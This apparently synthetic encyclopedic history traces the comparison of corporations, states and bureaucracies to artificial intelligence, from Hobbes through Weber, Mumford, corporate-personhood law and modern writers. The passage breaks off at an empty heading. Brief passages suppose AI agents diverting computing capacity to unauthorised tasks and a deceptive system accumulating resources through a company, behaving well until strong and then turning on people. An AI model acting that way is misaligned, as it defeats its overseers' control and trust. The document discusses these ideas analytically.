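# History of the Comparison Between Corporations and Artificial Intelligence

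## The claim that firms, markets and states are artificial intelligences

Some writers hold that companies, states and markets are already artificial intelligences (AIs). They argue that people have spent centuries building systems that gather information, pursue goals and act on a scale no individual can match, and that the people inside these systems only partly control them. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a December 2017 speech, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2018) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs". People still use the name "slow AI" for a corporation pictured as an AI that runs at human speed.

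People have made this comparison for different purposes. Stross saw little evidence that human-like machine minds were coming soon and wanted his audience to look at companies instead. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, also wanted attention on companies. He thought the risk of a robot takeover very small and asked what responsibilities corporations should bear. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) asked who answers for a harm when a firm or a machine caused it and no individual is fully responsible. An online essay, *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists*, uses markets to argue that superintelligence should not be feared. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis was more worried. In a talk published by Edge, a website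 for essays by scientists, he described corporations and nation states as early intelligences with emergent goals "not necessarily well aligned with our goals". The comparison probably has more than one meaning, since it can both raise and calm fears about AI.

### Terms from AI research

An optimizer is a process that searches a set of options A for the option a that scores highest on some measure R(a). It doesn't have to involve a computer or a mind, and natural selection roughly fits the definition.

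The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend or, in the notation above, of getting R right. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) counts an AI as misaligned whenever the reward function behind its choices differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. This standard is strict, because almost any objective that somebody can write down departs from human welfare somewhere. In practice, the harm depends largely on how hard the system optimizes its objective where the two differ.

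A large language model is a statistical model, trained on vast amounts of text, that can produce text and carry out tasks. An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around such a model, that works through many steps towards a goal with little supervision. Companies have begun to employ AI agents, and the resulting alignment problem resembles one they already have with employees. Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task nobody authorised, much as an employee might run a private business on office time. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treats both cases as a single problem of making semi-autonomous agents, human or algorithmic, serve the organization's objectives.

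The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It can improve itself but cannot change its goal, so it turns all the metal it can reach into paperclips, even if this harms the people who built it. Competence and the wrong goal are enough to produce this outcome, without any malice. A related thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with different final goals will seek the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a machine for making paperclips and a machine for curing malaria would both need to stay switched on to do their tasks.

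A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, based on speed, the combination of many lesser minds, and quality of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, an explainer from a site about the dangers of advanced AI, describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine might become superintelligent through a hypothetical process he called an intelligence explosion. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a successor better than itself, and the successor could do the same.

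### What incorporation does

In law, a company is an artificial person, an entity other than a human being that can own property in its own name, owe debts, make contracts, sue and be sued. Incorporation creates this entity, which continues when its members leave or die, a feature lawyers call perpetual succession. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at what they put in. In Britain, as Stross recounts, the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 let people register a company for a fee, and limited liability came later. Political theorists, including Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, have also used the idea of an artificial person to describe the state.

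A company doesn't need intelligence to have these legal powers. A shell company with one bank account and no staff has much the same powers as a carmaker. Kuipers accepts this. He regards the agency of a tiny corporation as indistinguishable from that of its creators, and he confines his argument to large, lasting corporations. Incorporation therefore explains why people call a company artificial and speak of it as an actor, but the case for calling it intelligent needs another basis. Markets lack even this legal status, so nobody can sue the wheat market or sign a contract with it.

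*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes extending the corporate form to AI agents through the "A-corp", a company that would keep their assets where courts can monitor and confiscate them. One worry is that a deceptive system could use its company to gather resources, behave well until it was strong enough, and then turn on people. The paper argues that such a system would want resources anyway and, without a company, would seek them in less visible ways.

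### Four versions of the claim

The sentence "a corporation is an AI" can be meant literally or as a figure of speech. It can also mean that corporations and AIs work in similar ways, or that corporations are a historical precedent for AI. These claims differ in strength, and evidence for a weaker one gives little support to a stronger one.

List argues that group agents, such as firms and states, are a special case of AI systems. He defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how it would like them to be, and can act on its surroundings in light of both. Economists explain what firms do, and international relations scholars explain what states do, by ascribing such beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if an explanation cannot do without a property, there are provisional grounds for thinking the property is real. He adds that agency can run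 on different kinds of hardware, which is biological in animals, electronic in robots and social in group agents.

The claim that firms, markets and states are artificial intelligences is true only if describing what Microsoft intends, for example, explains something that describing its managers, shareholders and rules cannot. "Artificial intelligence" would also have to mean artificial agency in general, without reference to computers. Kuipers argues more directly, starting from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition, but Kuipers also requires knowledge and inference, and he finds both in large companies. They hold knowledge in files and in their employees' heads and skills, and they draw inferences through set business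 processes or when staff check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anybody acts on it.

The image of social hardware hides a difference that List himself notes. People make up a group agent, whereas they only design an AI system and start it. If every engineer at an AI laboratory resigned, a finished model could keep running for a time, but a firm with no machines to act for it could do nothing if its whole staff resigned.

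Markets fit List's version badly. Prices carry information, so they might count as beliefs, but it is hard to say what would count as a market's desires. *We shouldn’t fear superintelligence because it already exists* avoids this problem by measuring intelligence as the ability to produce goods and services, and by comparing markets with unorganized humans. Markets are far more intelligent by that measure. This shows that trade is productive, which few people doubt, but leaves open whether a market exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

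A more cautious claim is that firms and AI systems share a mechanism, without being the same thing. In a post on Stross's speech, the technology and culture blog Boing Boing (2017) wrote that corporations show what happens when people build "machines" to optimize for one kind of growth above all moral considerations. This would be true if companies chose their actions by a single measure and pursued it hard, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Kuipers quotes a 1919 Michigan ruling, *Dodge v. Ford*, that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. He also cites later decisions and legal scholars that let boards weigh the interests of employees, creditors and the community, provided they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. In his reading, companies that pursue only profit are common, but the law does not require them to. Competition may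 also push firms toward profit, since those that lose money tend to disappear. Even so, Stross allows that real companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, have several agendas at once, including the wishes of whoever is in charge.

Another proposed shared mechanism involves no goal. A paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, groups markets, bureaucracies and machines together because all of them reduce reality to narrow inputs (prices, entries on forms, bits) and look for patterns in them. Markets fit this description very well, and better than they fit one based on goals. But the description supports a different conclusion. A system that finds patterns without pursuing anything is not a paperclip maximizer, so showing that a ministry processes information as a computer does is not enough to show that it will grab resources as a misaligned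 AI might. The paper accordingly addresses different dangers, chiefly what bureaucracies and markets will do with machine intelligence once they have it.

The argument from precedent is that people have made powerful artificial agents before and can learn from how that went. It does not require that these earlier agents be identical to AI or work by the same mechanism. Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, describes governments and corporations as ambitious, semi-autonomous constructions that people designed to serve them. The political theorist David Runciman (2023) bases his book *The Handover* on the same idea. He argues that modern states and corporations, unlike ancient Rome or the medieval church, follow a blueprint that works in very different places and with very different people. He also argues that they remade human life so thoroughly over the past few centuries that the change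 deserves the name "the First Singularity". ("The Singularity" is a popular term for a future transformation of human life through AI.) The change came with longer lives and greater wealth, but also with colonial exploitation and world wars.

A precedent supports a forecast only if the old case resembles the new one in the factors that decided the outcome, and Runciman himself gives the main reason to doubt that it does here. He writes that states and corporations have so far not been able to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up, and that thinking machines may change that. If states and companies stayed within bounds because they depended on human staff, the past few centuries are a poor guide to machines that can do without people. There has also been only one such transformation, which is little evidence for a general rule.

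Finally, some writers openly use the comparison as a figure of speech. Punya Mishra, in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*, an essay on AI and education, explains that he speaks of what corporations want because he has no better language for complex systems that make decisions. A figure of speech does not have to be true, but it should help people think and should not bring in conclusions that haven't been argued for. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of 55 analogies for AI, including markets and bureaucracies, holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose.

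Metaphors do have effects, though. The same survey describes a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" tended to recommend law-and-order policies, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on public-health-style measures. A majority of the second group still favored law and order, but it was a smaller majority than in the first. Mishra's essay shows how easily a writer can move from the weak version to a strong one. After his disclaimer, he suggests that expecting a corporation to act ethically may be like expecting a paperclip maximizer to stop before using up the planet. That follows only if companies really are single-minded optimizers, and a metaphor cannot establish that claim about mechanism.

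### Influence and resemblance

Once the phrase "slow AI" existed, many older texts began to look like anticipations of it. Because a text can resemble a later idea without having influenced it, a history of the comparison should count an earlier source as an influence only if a later writer cites it or a chain of readers connects the two.

Some lines of influence are easy to document. Within days of Stross's speech, the Boing Boing post recommended it and named the writer Ted Chiang and the post's own author as people who shared the view. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a notice on an economics website, then presented Stross's companies as a template for thinking about the arrival of non-human intelligence, and Mishra credits Stross by name. List's notes instead cite the philosopher Migle Laukyte, a 1992 article by the legal scholar Lawrence Solum on legal personhood for AI, and Bostrom.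 Runciman begins from the seventeenth-century picture of the state as an automaton, which makes Hobbes an ancestor of Runciman's version of the claim, but not of the others. Political theory also had direct contact with AI research when Runciman (2017) gave a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines*, to a symposium at a leading machine-learning conference, though this does not prove that anyone in the audience went on to use the idea.

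In 2012 Kuipers wrote that corporations devour one another and that people are to corporations somewhat as cells are to a body. Stross used both images in 2017. He may have read Kuipers, but both images are old and come easily to anyone who thinks of a company as a living thing, so the similarity alone doesn't show that Kuipers influenced him. The rule will miss some real influence, because people also pick up ideas in conversation and don't cite them.

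Stross quotes Stewart Kyd, who in the 1790s defined the corporation as having "perpetual succession under an artificial form", and admits that he took the passage from Wikipedia. Kyd is thus a documented source for Stross's wording, but the passage is about property, contracts and lawsuits, and does not suggest that a corporation might be intelligent.

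## The state and the company as artificial persons

The best-known account of the state as an artificial person comes from *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651, in the last year of the English civil wars. Hobbes argues in the *Introduction* that life is only a motion of limbs that begins from some part within, so "Engines that move themselves by springs and wheeles as doth a watch" can be said to have an artificial life. He adds that people can imitate a man as well as an animal. He describes the state, or commonwealth, as an "Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than a natural one, that people made to protect themselves.

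In Hobbes's artificial man, sovereignty is the soul, magistrates are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move each joint to do its duty. Counsellors are the memory, and equity and laws are "an artificiall Reason and Will". The people's safety is the artificial man's business, and civil war is its death. The parts are people, their wealth, and the rules and agreements among them, although the description looks rather like a design for an intelligent machine. Hobbes writes that man is both the material of the commonwealth and its maker.

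In the fifth chapter, *Of Reason, and Science*, Hobbes writes that reason is "nothing but Reckoning", a passage that historians of AI quote. He means adding and subtracting the consequences of the names people have agreed on for their thoughts. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation and two affirmations to make a syllogism, and lawyers add laws and facts to find out whether somebody acted rightly.

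Hobbes is describing people who reason with words, and he doesn't say that the state reckons. He also says that a sum isn't correct just because many people have approved it. In his view, when two parties disagree about what reason requires, they must accept an arbitrator's judgement or come to blows. If the state's artificial reason works in the same way, it mainly ends disputes, and Hobbes doesn't suggest that it calculates better than a person does.

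In the same chapter, Hobbes lists metaphor among the causes of absurd conclusions. He allows it in common speech but not in "reckoning, and seeking of truth". By his own rule, the watch and the artificial man in the introduction prove nothing about the state, so he needs a separate argument that a crowd can be one person.

### How a multitude becomes one person

In chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", Hobbes defines a person as anyone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of somebody or something else. The Latin *persona* meant a stage mask, and Hobbes calls someone who speaks or acts for another an actor. If the other has given him the right to do so, the other is the author and owns what the actor does. An agent who makes a contract therefore binds his principal as if the principal had made it, but only if the agent acts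 within his authority.

Hobbes argues that a thing can be represented even if it has no mind. A rector can represent a church and an overseer can represent a bridge, which he calls representation "by Fiction". A bridge can't authorise anybody, so the overseer gets his authority from whoever owns or governs it. Hobbes concludes that bridges can have representatives only where a government already exists.

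Hobbes held that a crowd is naturally many people and becomes one person only when one man or one assembly represents it with the consent of every member. He wrote that "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented" makes it one person. If the representative is an assembly, each vote against a proposal cancels a vote for it, so a vote of 60 to 40 leaves 20 uncontradicted votes, which count as the voice of the whole. A tie often leaves the assembly unable to speak or act for the group.

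Hobbes founds the state on this idea in the next chapter, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*. Every man in effect tells every other that he gives up his right to govern himself to a certain man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. The multitude is then "One Person", the sovereign acts for it, and each subject is an author of whatever it does. Hobbes argues that ants and bees can live together without a ruler because their private good and common good coincide, whereas people compete for honour, think themselves wiser than their governors, and can talk one another into mistaking evil for good. Writers who use the ant colony as a model of collective intelligence are therefore using an example that Hobbes contrasted with the state.

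Scholars disagree about what sort of person the state is. In *The State of the Company* (2012), a study of Hobbes on corporations, Mathias Hein Jessen notes that the historian Quentin Skinner calls it an artificial person, while Runciman calls it a person by fiction. Both accept that the state is distinct from the ruler and the subjects and can act only through a representative. On either reading, it has no mind beyond those of the people who act for it. If a king rules, the state's decisions are as intelligent as the king and his counsellors.

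### Companies inside the commonwealth

Hobbes turns to smaller groups in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*. A "system" is any number of people joined in one interest or one business, and it is regular if somebody represents the whole. The commonwealth is the only regular system that answers to nobody else. Towns, universities, colonies and trading companies are subordinate, and Hobbes calls those the sovereign authorises "Persons in Law". People who gather at a market form an irregular system, which is not a person because nobody represents it.

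In Hobbes's account, a company's representative has only the powers that the sovereign's letters and the general law allow him, and anything he does beyond them is his own act. If an assembly votes for something unlawful, the sovereign can fine the company or dissolve it, which Hobbes compares to a death sentence. Members who voted against the act or stayed away are innocent. He thinks merchants incorporate to become the only buyers and only sellers in a trade. An outsider who lends to their company can demand the whole debt from any one member.

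Hein Jessen recounts that Hobbes owned shares and, between 1622 and 1624, attended many meetings of the Virginia Company and the Somers Islands Company, which settled Bermuda. Hein Jessen argues that this experience influenced Hobbes's theory of the state, but the evidence is circumstantial. The merchants in chapter 22 of *Leviathan* trade on their own account and share little beyond the cost of ships and crews. This description fits the older regulated companies better than the new joint-stock companies, which had a permanent legal personality separate from their owners.

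Since companies and states have the same structure, Hobbes worried that companies might become rivals to the state. In chapter 29 he calls corporations "many lesser Common-wealths in the bowels of a greater", like worms in a man's entrails. Hein Jessen takes this to refer first to city corporations such as London, which had supported Parliament in the civil war. Hobbes was afraid of losing control of something people had made, but he saw the threat as coming from other people with money and soldiers.

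### Hobbes as an ancestor of AI

The philosopher John Haugeland called Hobbes the grandfather of AI in his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*. In an essay introducing cognitive science, he described Hobbes's line about reckoning as "the earliest expression of the computational view of thought". Chapter 5 of *Leviathan* largely supports him, since Hobbes held that reasoning consists of operations on symbols and that these operations are the same in geometry, logic and law.

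The philosopher Marcelo Dascal objects to treating Hobbes as a forerunner of the physical symbol system hypothesis, an influential thesis in early AI research that manipulating symbols is enough for intelligence. Hobbes's symbols are the words of ordinary language, whereas the modern hypothesis allows any inner code. A draft *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987), probably by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, holds that AI rests only on the theory that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour, not on the theory that intelligence is computation. Hobbes made the latter, bolder claim about human beings, and his chapter describes no machine that reckons.

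Haugeland treats Hobbes as a theorist of the individual mind. George Dyson's *Darwin among the machines* (1997), which is also about collective intelligence, puts him first in a line of thinkers who supposedly foresaw AI. *Evolutionary Idea*, a Los Angeles Times review from the same year, describes the book's thesis as the claim that the world's networked computers together amount to a form of intelligent life. *Retrospect — Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (2009), an article in the magazine Make, says Hobbes believed that institutions and "the ingenuity of its machines" would make the commonwealth coalesce into Leviathan, and adds that his book suggested the arrival of an artificial intelligence.

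In *Leviathan*, subjects create the state by agreement, without any help from machines, and the state's reason consists of equity and laws. The introduction describes the state as an artificial man, and chapter 5 describes reasoning as reckoning. A reader can combine these ideas to get a state that computes, but Hobbes did not. He is a documented source for later writers who cite him, but the book doesn't support the later idea that he described the state as an AI.

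### Three theories of the corporation

Lawyers had a narrower problem than Hobbes, which was to decide who was liable when a monastery owed money or a railway injured a passenger. From the Middle Ages onwards, jurists gave competing accounts of what kind of thing such a body was.

Accounts of the fiction theory usually start with Pope Innocent IV, a canon lawyer who wrote in the thirteenth century that the law pretends a college, or corporate body, is one person. He held that a corporation could not be excommunicated because it had no soul. In England, Sir Edward Coke's report of the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), a dispute over a London charity, described a corporation as "invisible, immortal" and incapable of treason because it had no soul. In 1840 the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny gave the theory its modern form. He wrote that legal persons are artificial subjects that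 exist only by legal fiction, and that they can own property but can't will or act, so they need others to act for them, as infants do.

The concession theory holds that corporate personality comes from the state, which alone can create a corporation and grant it powers, much as Hobbes thought. The standard American case is *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), in which New Hampshire had tried to take control of the college by rewriting its royal charter. For the Supreme Court, Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", with only the properties that its charter gave it. The college still won, because the Court treated the charter as a contract that the state could not break. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, concludes that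 the fiction and concession theories amount to the same thing, since in both, corporations are persons because a legal system chooses to treat them as persons.

The German legal historian Otto von Gierke argued that guilds, towns and companies are real groups with a will of their own before any state recognises them. The English historian F. W. Maitland, who translated part of his work in 1900, summarised Gierke's view that a group is "a living organism and a real person" that acts through its members as a man acts through his brain, mouth and hand.

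*Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915) comes close to this real-entity theory. A ship with defective boilers ran aground and its cargo burned. A statute excused shipowners who were not themselves at fault, but the House of Lords refused the company this defence because the fault of the director who managed the ship counted as the company's own. Lord Haldane called such a person the company's "directing mind and will". He also called a corporation an abstraction with no mind of its own, so the case supports Gierke less than that phrase suggests.

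Suppose a bakery company's van driver runs a red light while making deliveries and injures a cyclist, who sues the company. On the fiction theory, only the driver did anything. The company has no will, so it can't have been careless, and it pays because a legal rule moves the cost to it. Savigny himself thought a legal person could not commit a wrong.

Under the concession theory, a company's liability depends on what the state authorised. Some nineteenth-century companies argued that an injury could not be their act because no charter had empowered them to injure anyone. Courts came to reject this defence, and a concession theorist can reply that the state made liability a condition of the grant. Hobbes held that when a representative does something that neither the company's letters patent nor the law authorises, the act is the representative's own. If that rule also covers drivers, he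 would probably not have held the company liable.

Under Gierke's theory, a company can itself do wrong, but only through people who serve as its organs, and a van driver hardly qualifies. The theory fits better if the directors set a delivery schedule that no driver could keep without speeding, because the carelessness would then lie in the company's own decision.

The cyclist would normally win today in England or America whichever theory the judge held, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. The same rule applies to a human baker who owns one van, so a company's having to pay does not show that the company itself acted.

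### Whether the theories decide anything

*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) fits badly with a theory that legal personality recognises a group will, because one man made the company's decisions. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which his wife and five of his children held one share each and he held the rest. The company gave him secured debt as part of the price. When the business failed, the liquidator argued that the company was only Salomon under another name and that he should pay its debts. The House of Lords held that the company was a different person from its shareholders, so Salomon did not owe its debts, and his secured claim came ahead of those of the ordinary creditors.

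*Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) is famous for a statement outside the Court's opinion. The railroad claimed that a California tax denied it the equal protection of the laws, which the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees to any person. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad on the narrow ground that the state had wrongly included fences in the assessment. But the court reporter, J. C. Bancroft Davis, added a statement by Chief Justice Morrison Waite to his headnote, the summary printed above a decision. According to Davis, Waite said before the argument that all the justices thought the amendment covered corporations. Later courts cited the case for this point, although a headnote has no legal force and the justices had given no reasons and no theory of what a corporation is.

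In "The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality", a 1926 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the American philosopher John Dewey observed that courts and legislators do their work without agreement about the nature of personality, "sometimes without any conception or theory at all", a passage that Chesterman quotes. Dewey argued that each theory had served opposite sides. The concession theory, for example, can justify strict state control of corporations, yet Marshall stated a version of it in a decision that favored a college over a state. People could use the theory that groups have real personality either to demand freedom for trade unions or to make unions pay damages from their funds.

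Dewey held that "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. A legal person is something with rights and duties, and the useful question for him was what difference those rights and duties make. He pointed out that trees and molecules would behave the same way with or without legal duties.

Dewey's argument weakens any comparison with AI that rests on legal personality alone. It does not affect the arguments of List and Kuipers, which rest on what large organizations do. Dewey's method may even support them, since it replaces a question about essences with a factual one about whether a group behaves differently from its members acting separately. The method also suggests judging proposals to make AI systems legal persons by asking what that status would change.

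### Corporate personality as a precedent for AI

Supporters of legal personhood for AI start from the fact that companies are legal persons and ask why an AI system could not be one too. Lawrence Solum's 1992 article "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences", which Chesterman calls seminal, considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for somebody else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Hundreds of AI experts protested in an open letter. A 2020 draft Parliament report on intellectual property opposed giving AI legal personality of any kind.

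The case for giving AI systems legal personality is mostly practical. If nobody can predict or control what a system does, there may be no person clearly to blame when it harms someone, but a system that owned property could at least pay the victim. Corporations are legal persons without bodies or souls, and legal systems have also recognised Indian temples and a New Zealand river as persons. *How to Count AIs* applies the corporate precedent directly with its "A-corp", a company that would hold an AI agent's assets. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that gaps in American business law might already allow a company with no human members. A person would set up the company, add an AI system as a member and then resign. Chesterman thinks this requires a somewhat tortured reading of the law.

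Chesterman accepts that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but he doubts that they should. He argues that the gaps in responsibility are often exaggerated. Trading algorithms already make contracts with one another on behalf of ordinary legal persons, and compulsory insurance could pay victims without creating a new kind of person. Legal personality might also shield manufacturers, who could move their risks to an electronic person with little money, just as investors use companies to limit their losses. Lawmakers tolerate this in companies because it encourages investment, and judges sometimes disregard a company's separate personality when its owners abuse it. A similar safeguard could work for AI, but Chesterman notes that if a human was manipulating the system to escape liability, the system probably did not deserve separate personality in the first place.

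A fine deters a company because it affects the human managers who act through it. As Chesterman points out, a fine would deter an AI system only if its programming made it seek economic gain. A system indifferent to money would be like Dewey's trees, which behave the same whether or not the law gives them duties. The A-corp proposal partly answers this by assuming that capable agents want resources and would therefore care about losing them, which is probably truer of some systems than others. Authorities that only want to stop a dangerous system can recall the product or revoke a licence without treating the system as a legal person.

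Some American legislators have tried to rule out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying it to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from owning property or serving as company directors or officers. The declaration about sentience adds little to the legal case against personhood, since companies are persons without being sentient. The rule about directors has more practical effect, though it largely repeats existing law, since most jurisdictions already require human directors. When a Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, the program had no legal standing as a director, and the firm later conceded that it had only treated Vital as an observer.

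## Bureaucracy as a machine made of people

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) tried to explain how a company or a ministry gets its work done, which legal personality does not explain. He repeatedly compared bureaucracy to a machine. At a conference in 1909, in remarks reprinted as *Max Weber on Bureaucratization in 1909*, he said that no machinery in the world worked as precisely or as cheaply as "this human machine".

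Weber's fullest account of bureaucracy is a chapter in *Economy and Society*, which his widow published after his death. The chapter covers firms, churches and political parties as well as ministries. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) describe the account as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model against which scholars can measure real cases.

In Weber's model, each office has fixed duties and limited powers. Higher offices supervise lower ones and hear appeals against their decisions, but a superior can't simply take over a subordinate's work. Officials work from written files and keep the office's money and letters apart from their own. They have trained for the job, do it full time for a salary, and apply general rules that they have to learn.

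Weber wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy compares with other organizations as a machine does with production by hand. He was comparing it with local notables, who were slow because they governed unpaid in their spare time, and with committees, which had to compromise between interests. A trained official who handles one kind of case all day gets quicker at it, the files let a successor carry on, and strict subordination avoids arguments over each step. Since officials decide by rules and "without regard for persons", outsiders can also predict their decisions. Weber thought capitalism required this calculability, since a factory owner needs to know in advance how the tax office and the courts will treat an investment. He thought bureaucracy worked better the more it was "dehumanized", meaning that officials kept love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their decisions.

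Weber came closest to describing a machine that processes information when he discussed judges. He mentioned the idea of the judge as an automaton that takes in legal documents and fees at the top and issues a verdict with reasons at the bottom. Lawyers of his day angrily rejected this idea, and Weber suspected they did so because a thoroughly bureaucratic justice system would come fairly close to it. The automaton is more like an old-fashioned computer program with written rules than a large language model, which learns from examples.

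Weber called the individual official a "small cog" in a mechanism that only the people at the top can start or stop. The mechanism works for whoever controls it, so an occupying army need only replace the top officials to use it. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that his ministers carried on without him. But Weber did not think bureaucracies were neutral tools, because officials share an interest in keeping the apparatus going, guard their secrets, and have expertise that their political masters lack.

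### Congealed mind and the iron cage

Weber (1918), in *Parliament and Government in Germany*, called a lifeless machine "congealed spirit" (*geronnener Geist*, where *Geist* can also mean mind). His translators find the phrase odd and suspect an echo of Karl Marx, who had described labour time as congealing, or of the philosopher Georg Simmel. Weber argued that this congealed mind enables a machine to rule the working day of the people who serve it. He found the same thing in the "living machine" of bureaucracy, with its trained specialists, regulations and hierarchy of obedience. Weber seems to mean that engineers' past decisions, built into a loom, set the weaver's pace, and that past decisions written into rules govern a clerk in much the same way.

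This passage is closer to the modern comparison than anything in Hobbes, because Weber puts machines and organizations in one class and says that both rule people. But the mind in both is fixed human thought, and neither does any new thinking. Weber also held that bureaucracy could not supply its own leadership. He thought an official who receives an order he believes is wrong should object and then carry it out as if he agreed with it, whereas a politician should threaten to resign. Weber blamed Germany's political failures after Bismarck on having excellent officials do the work of politicians.

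The phrase people usually attach to Weber's fears, the "iron cage", comes from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons's 1930 translation of *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism*. Weber argued in the book, first published in 1904–05, that Puritans worked hard out of religious duty and helped build an economic order that now forces everyone to work that way. The Puritan minister Richard Baxter had thought that care for worldly goods should lie on a believer's shoulders like a light cloak. Weber wrote that fate had turned the cloak into a *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, a casing as hard as steel, which Parsons translated as "iron cage".

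Scholars have since corrected him. *Das „stahlharte Gehäuse“* (Brühlmeier, 2024) points out that a *Gehäuse* need not be a cage, and that in 1905 Weber applied the image only to capitalism, extending it to bureaucracy later. *The “Iron Cage” and the “Shell as Hard as Steel”* (Baehr, 2001) prefers "shell", because a cage confines people but leaves their powers intact, whereas a shell suggests that capitalism has produced a new kind of being. If Baehr is right, the image is about how large organizations change the people inside them, as well as how they restrict them.

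By 1918 Weber thought that the factory and the office were together building the housing of a "future serfdom". People might have to submit to it, as the labourers of ancient Egypt had, if they came to value nothing except good administration and having officials provide for them. He expected state ownership of industry to make this worse, because private and public bureaucracies could then no longer check each other. He feared that organizations would serve people's material needs well while people lost the ability to govern themselves, a danger very different from the paperclip maximizer. The *Protestant Ethic* leaves open whether new prophets, a rebirth of old ideals or a "mechanized petrification" would follow, and Brühlmeier notes that Weber never chose between them.

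### Mumford's megamachine

Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine. In 1950, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote of "machines of flesh and blood", and the American writer Lewis Mumford later argued that some organizations literally were machines. In *The First Megamachine* (1966), Mumford claimed that the kings of early Egypt and Mesopotamia had built the first large power machine out of people about five thousand years ago. He developed the idea in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)* (1967).

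Mumford started from a definition by the nineteenth-century engineer Franz Reuleaux. In Mumford's version, a machine is a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialized function, that operates under human control to transmit motion and perform work. He argued that the labour force that built the pyramids fitted this definition because overseers had reduced each worker to a single mechanical task. He estimated that it had 100,000 men and produced roughly 10,000 horsepower, with little equipment beyond ramps, levers and sledges. In his view, archaeologists had overlooked the machine because its parts were people who went home when the work stopped, so it left no remains of its own.

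Mumford thought such a machine needed a priesthood and a bureaucracy to carry the king's orders to men out of his sight. Priests kept the calendar, watched the stars and upheld the belief that the king was divine. They had to keep their knowledge secret because ordinary people would otherwise have noticed the mistakes. Scribes, messengers and gang bosses passed commands down without changing them, and Mumford wrote that a classic bureaucracy "originates nothing".

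Even if Mumford is right, the megamachine is a precursor of the bulldozer more than of the computer. Reuleaux's definition of a machine concerns motion and work, and in Mumford's account the king, his architect and the priests did the thinking. The definition also requires human control, which people who worry about AI fear losing.

Mumford and Weber disagree about how long such systems last. Mumford thought the megamachine was fragile and fell apart once people stopped believing in the king, which was his explanation for the collapse of the Old Kingdom. Weber called a fully developed modern bureaucracy "practically indestructible", because the public depends on trained officials and can't improvise a replacement. Both claims can be true if reliance on experts holds an organization together better than belief in a king does.

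Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, argued that the megamachine had returned in the twentieth century, in Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the American nuclear weapons programme. In the American case, the wartime president replaced the king and a secret group of scientists replaced the priests. The modern version relied less on physical punishment and more on rewards, and it built rockets and reactors instead of pyramids. Mumford compared the computer to the sun god's all-seeing eye because it could let a central authority watch everybody. He had less confidence in its judgement, and in the 1966 article he had already compared the Pentagon's computers and game theorists to priests who read entrails, and found them not much more reliable. He also thought that automated factories still depended on people and only hid them from view.

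Captain Ahab says in *Moby-Dick* that his methods are sane and his purpose is mad, and Mumford said the same of the first atomic bombings and the weapons that followed. The description also fits the paperclip maximizer, but Mumford traced the mad purpose to human fantasies of absolute power rather than to a badly specified goal in a system that nobody intended to do harm.

### What the Egyptian evidence supports

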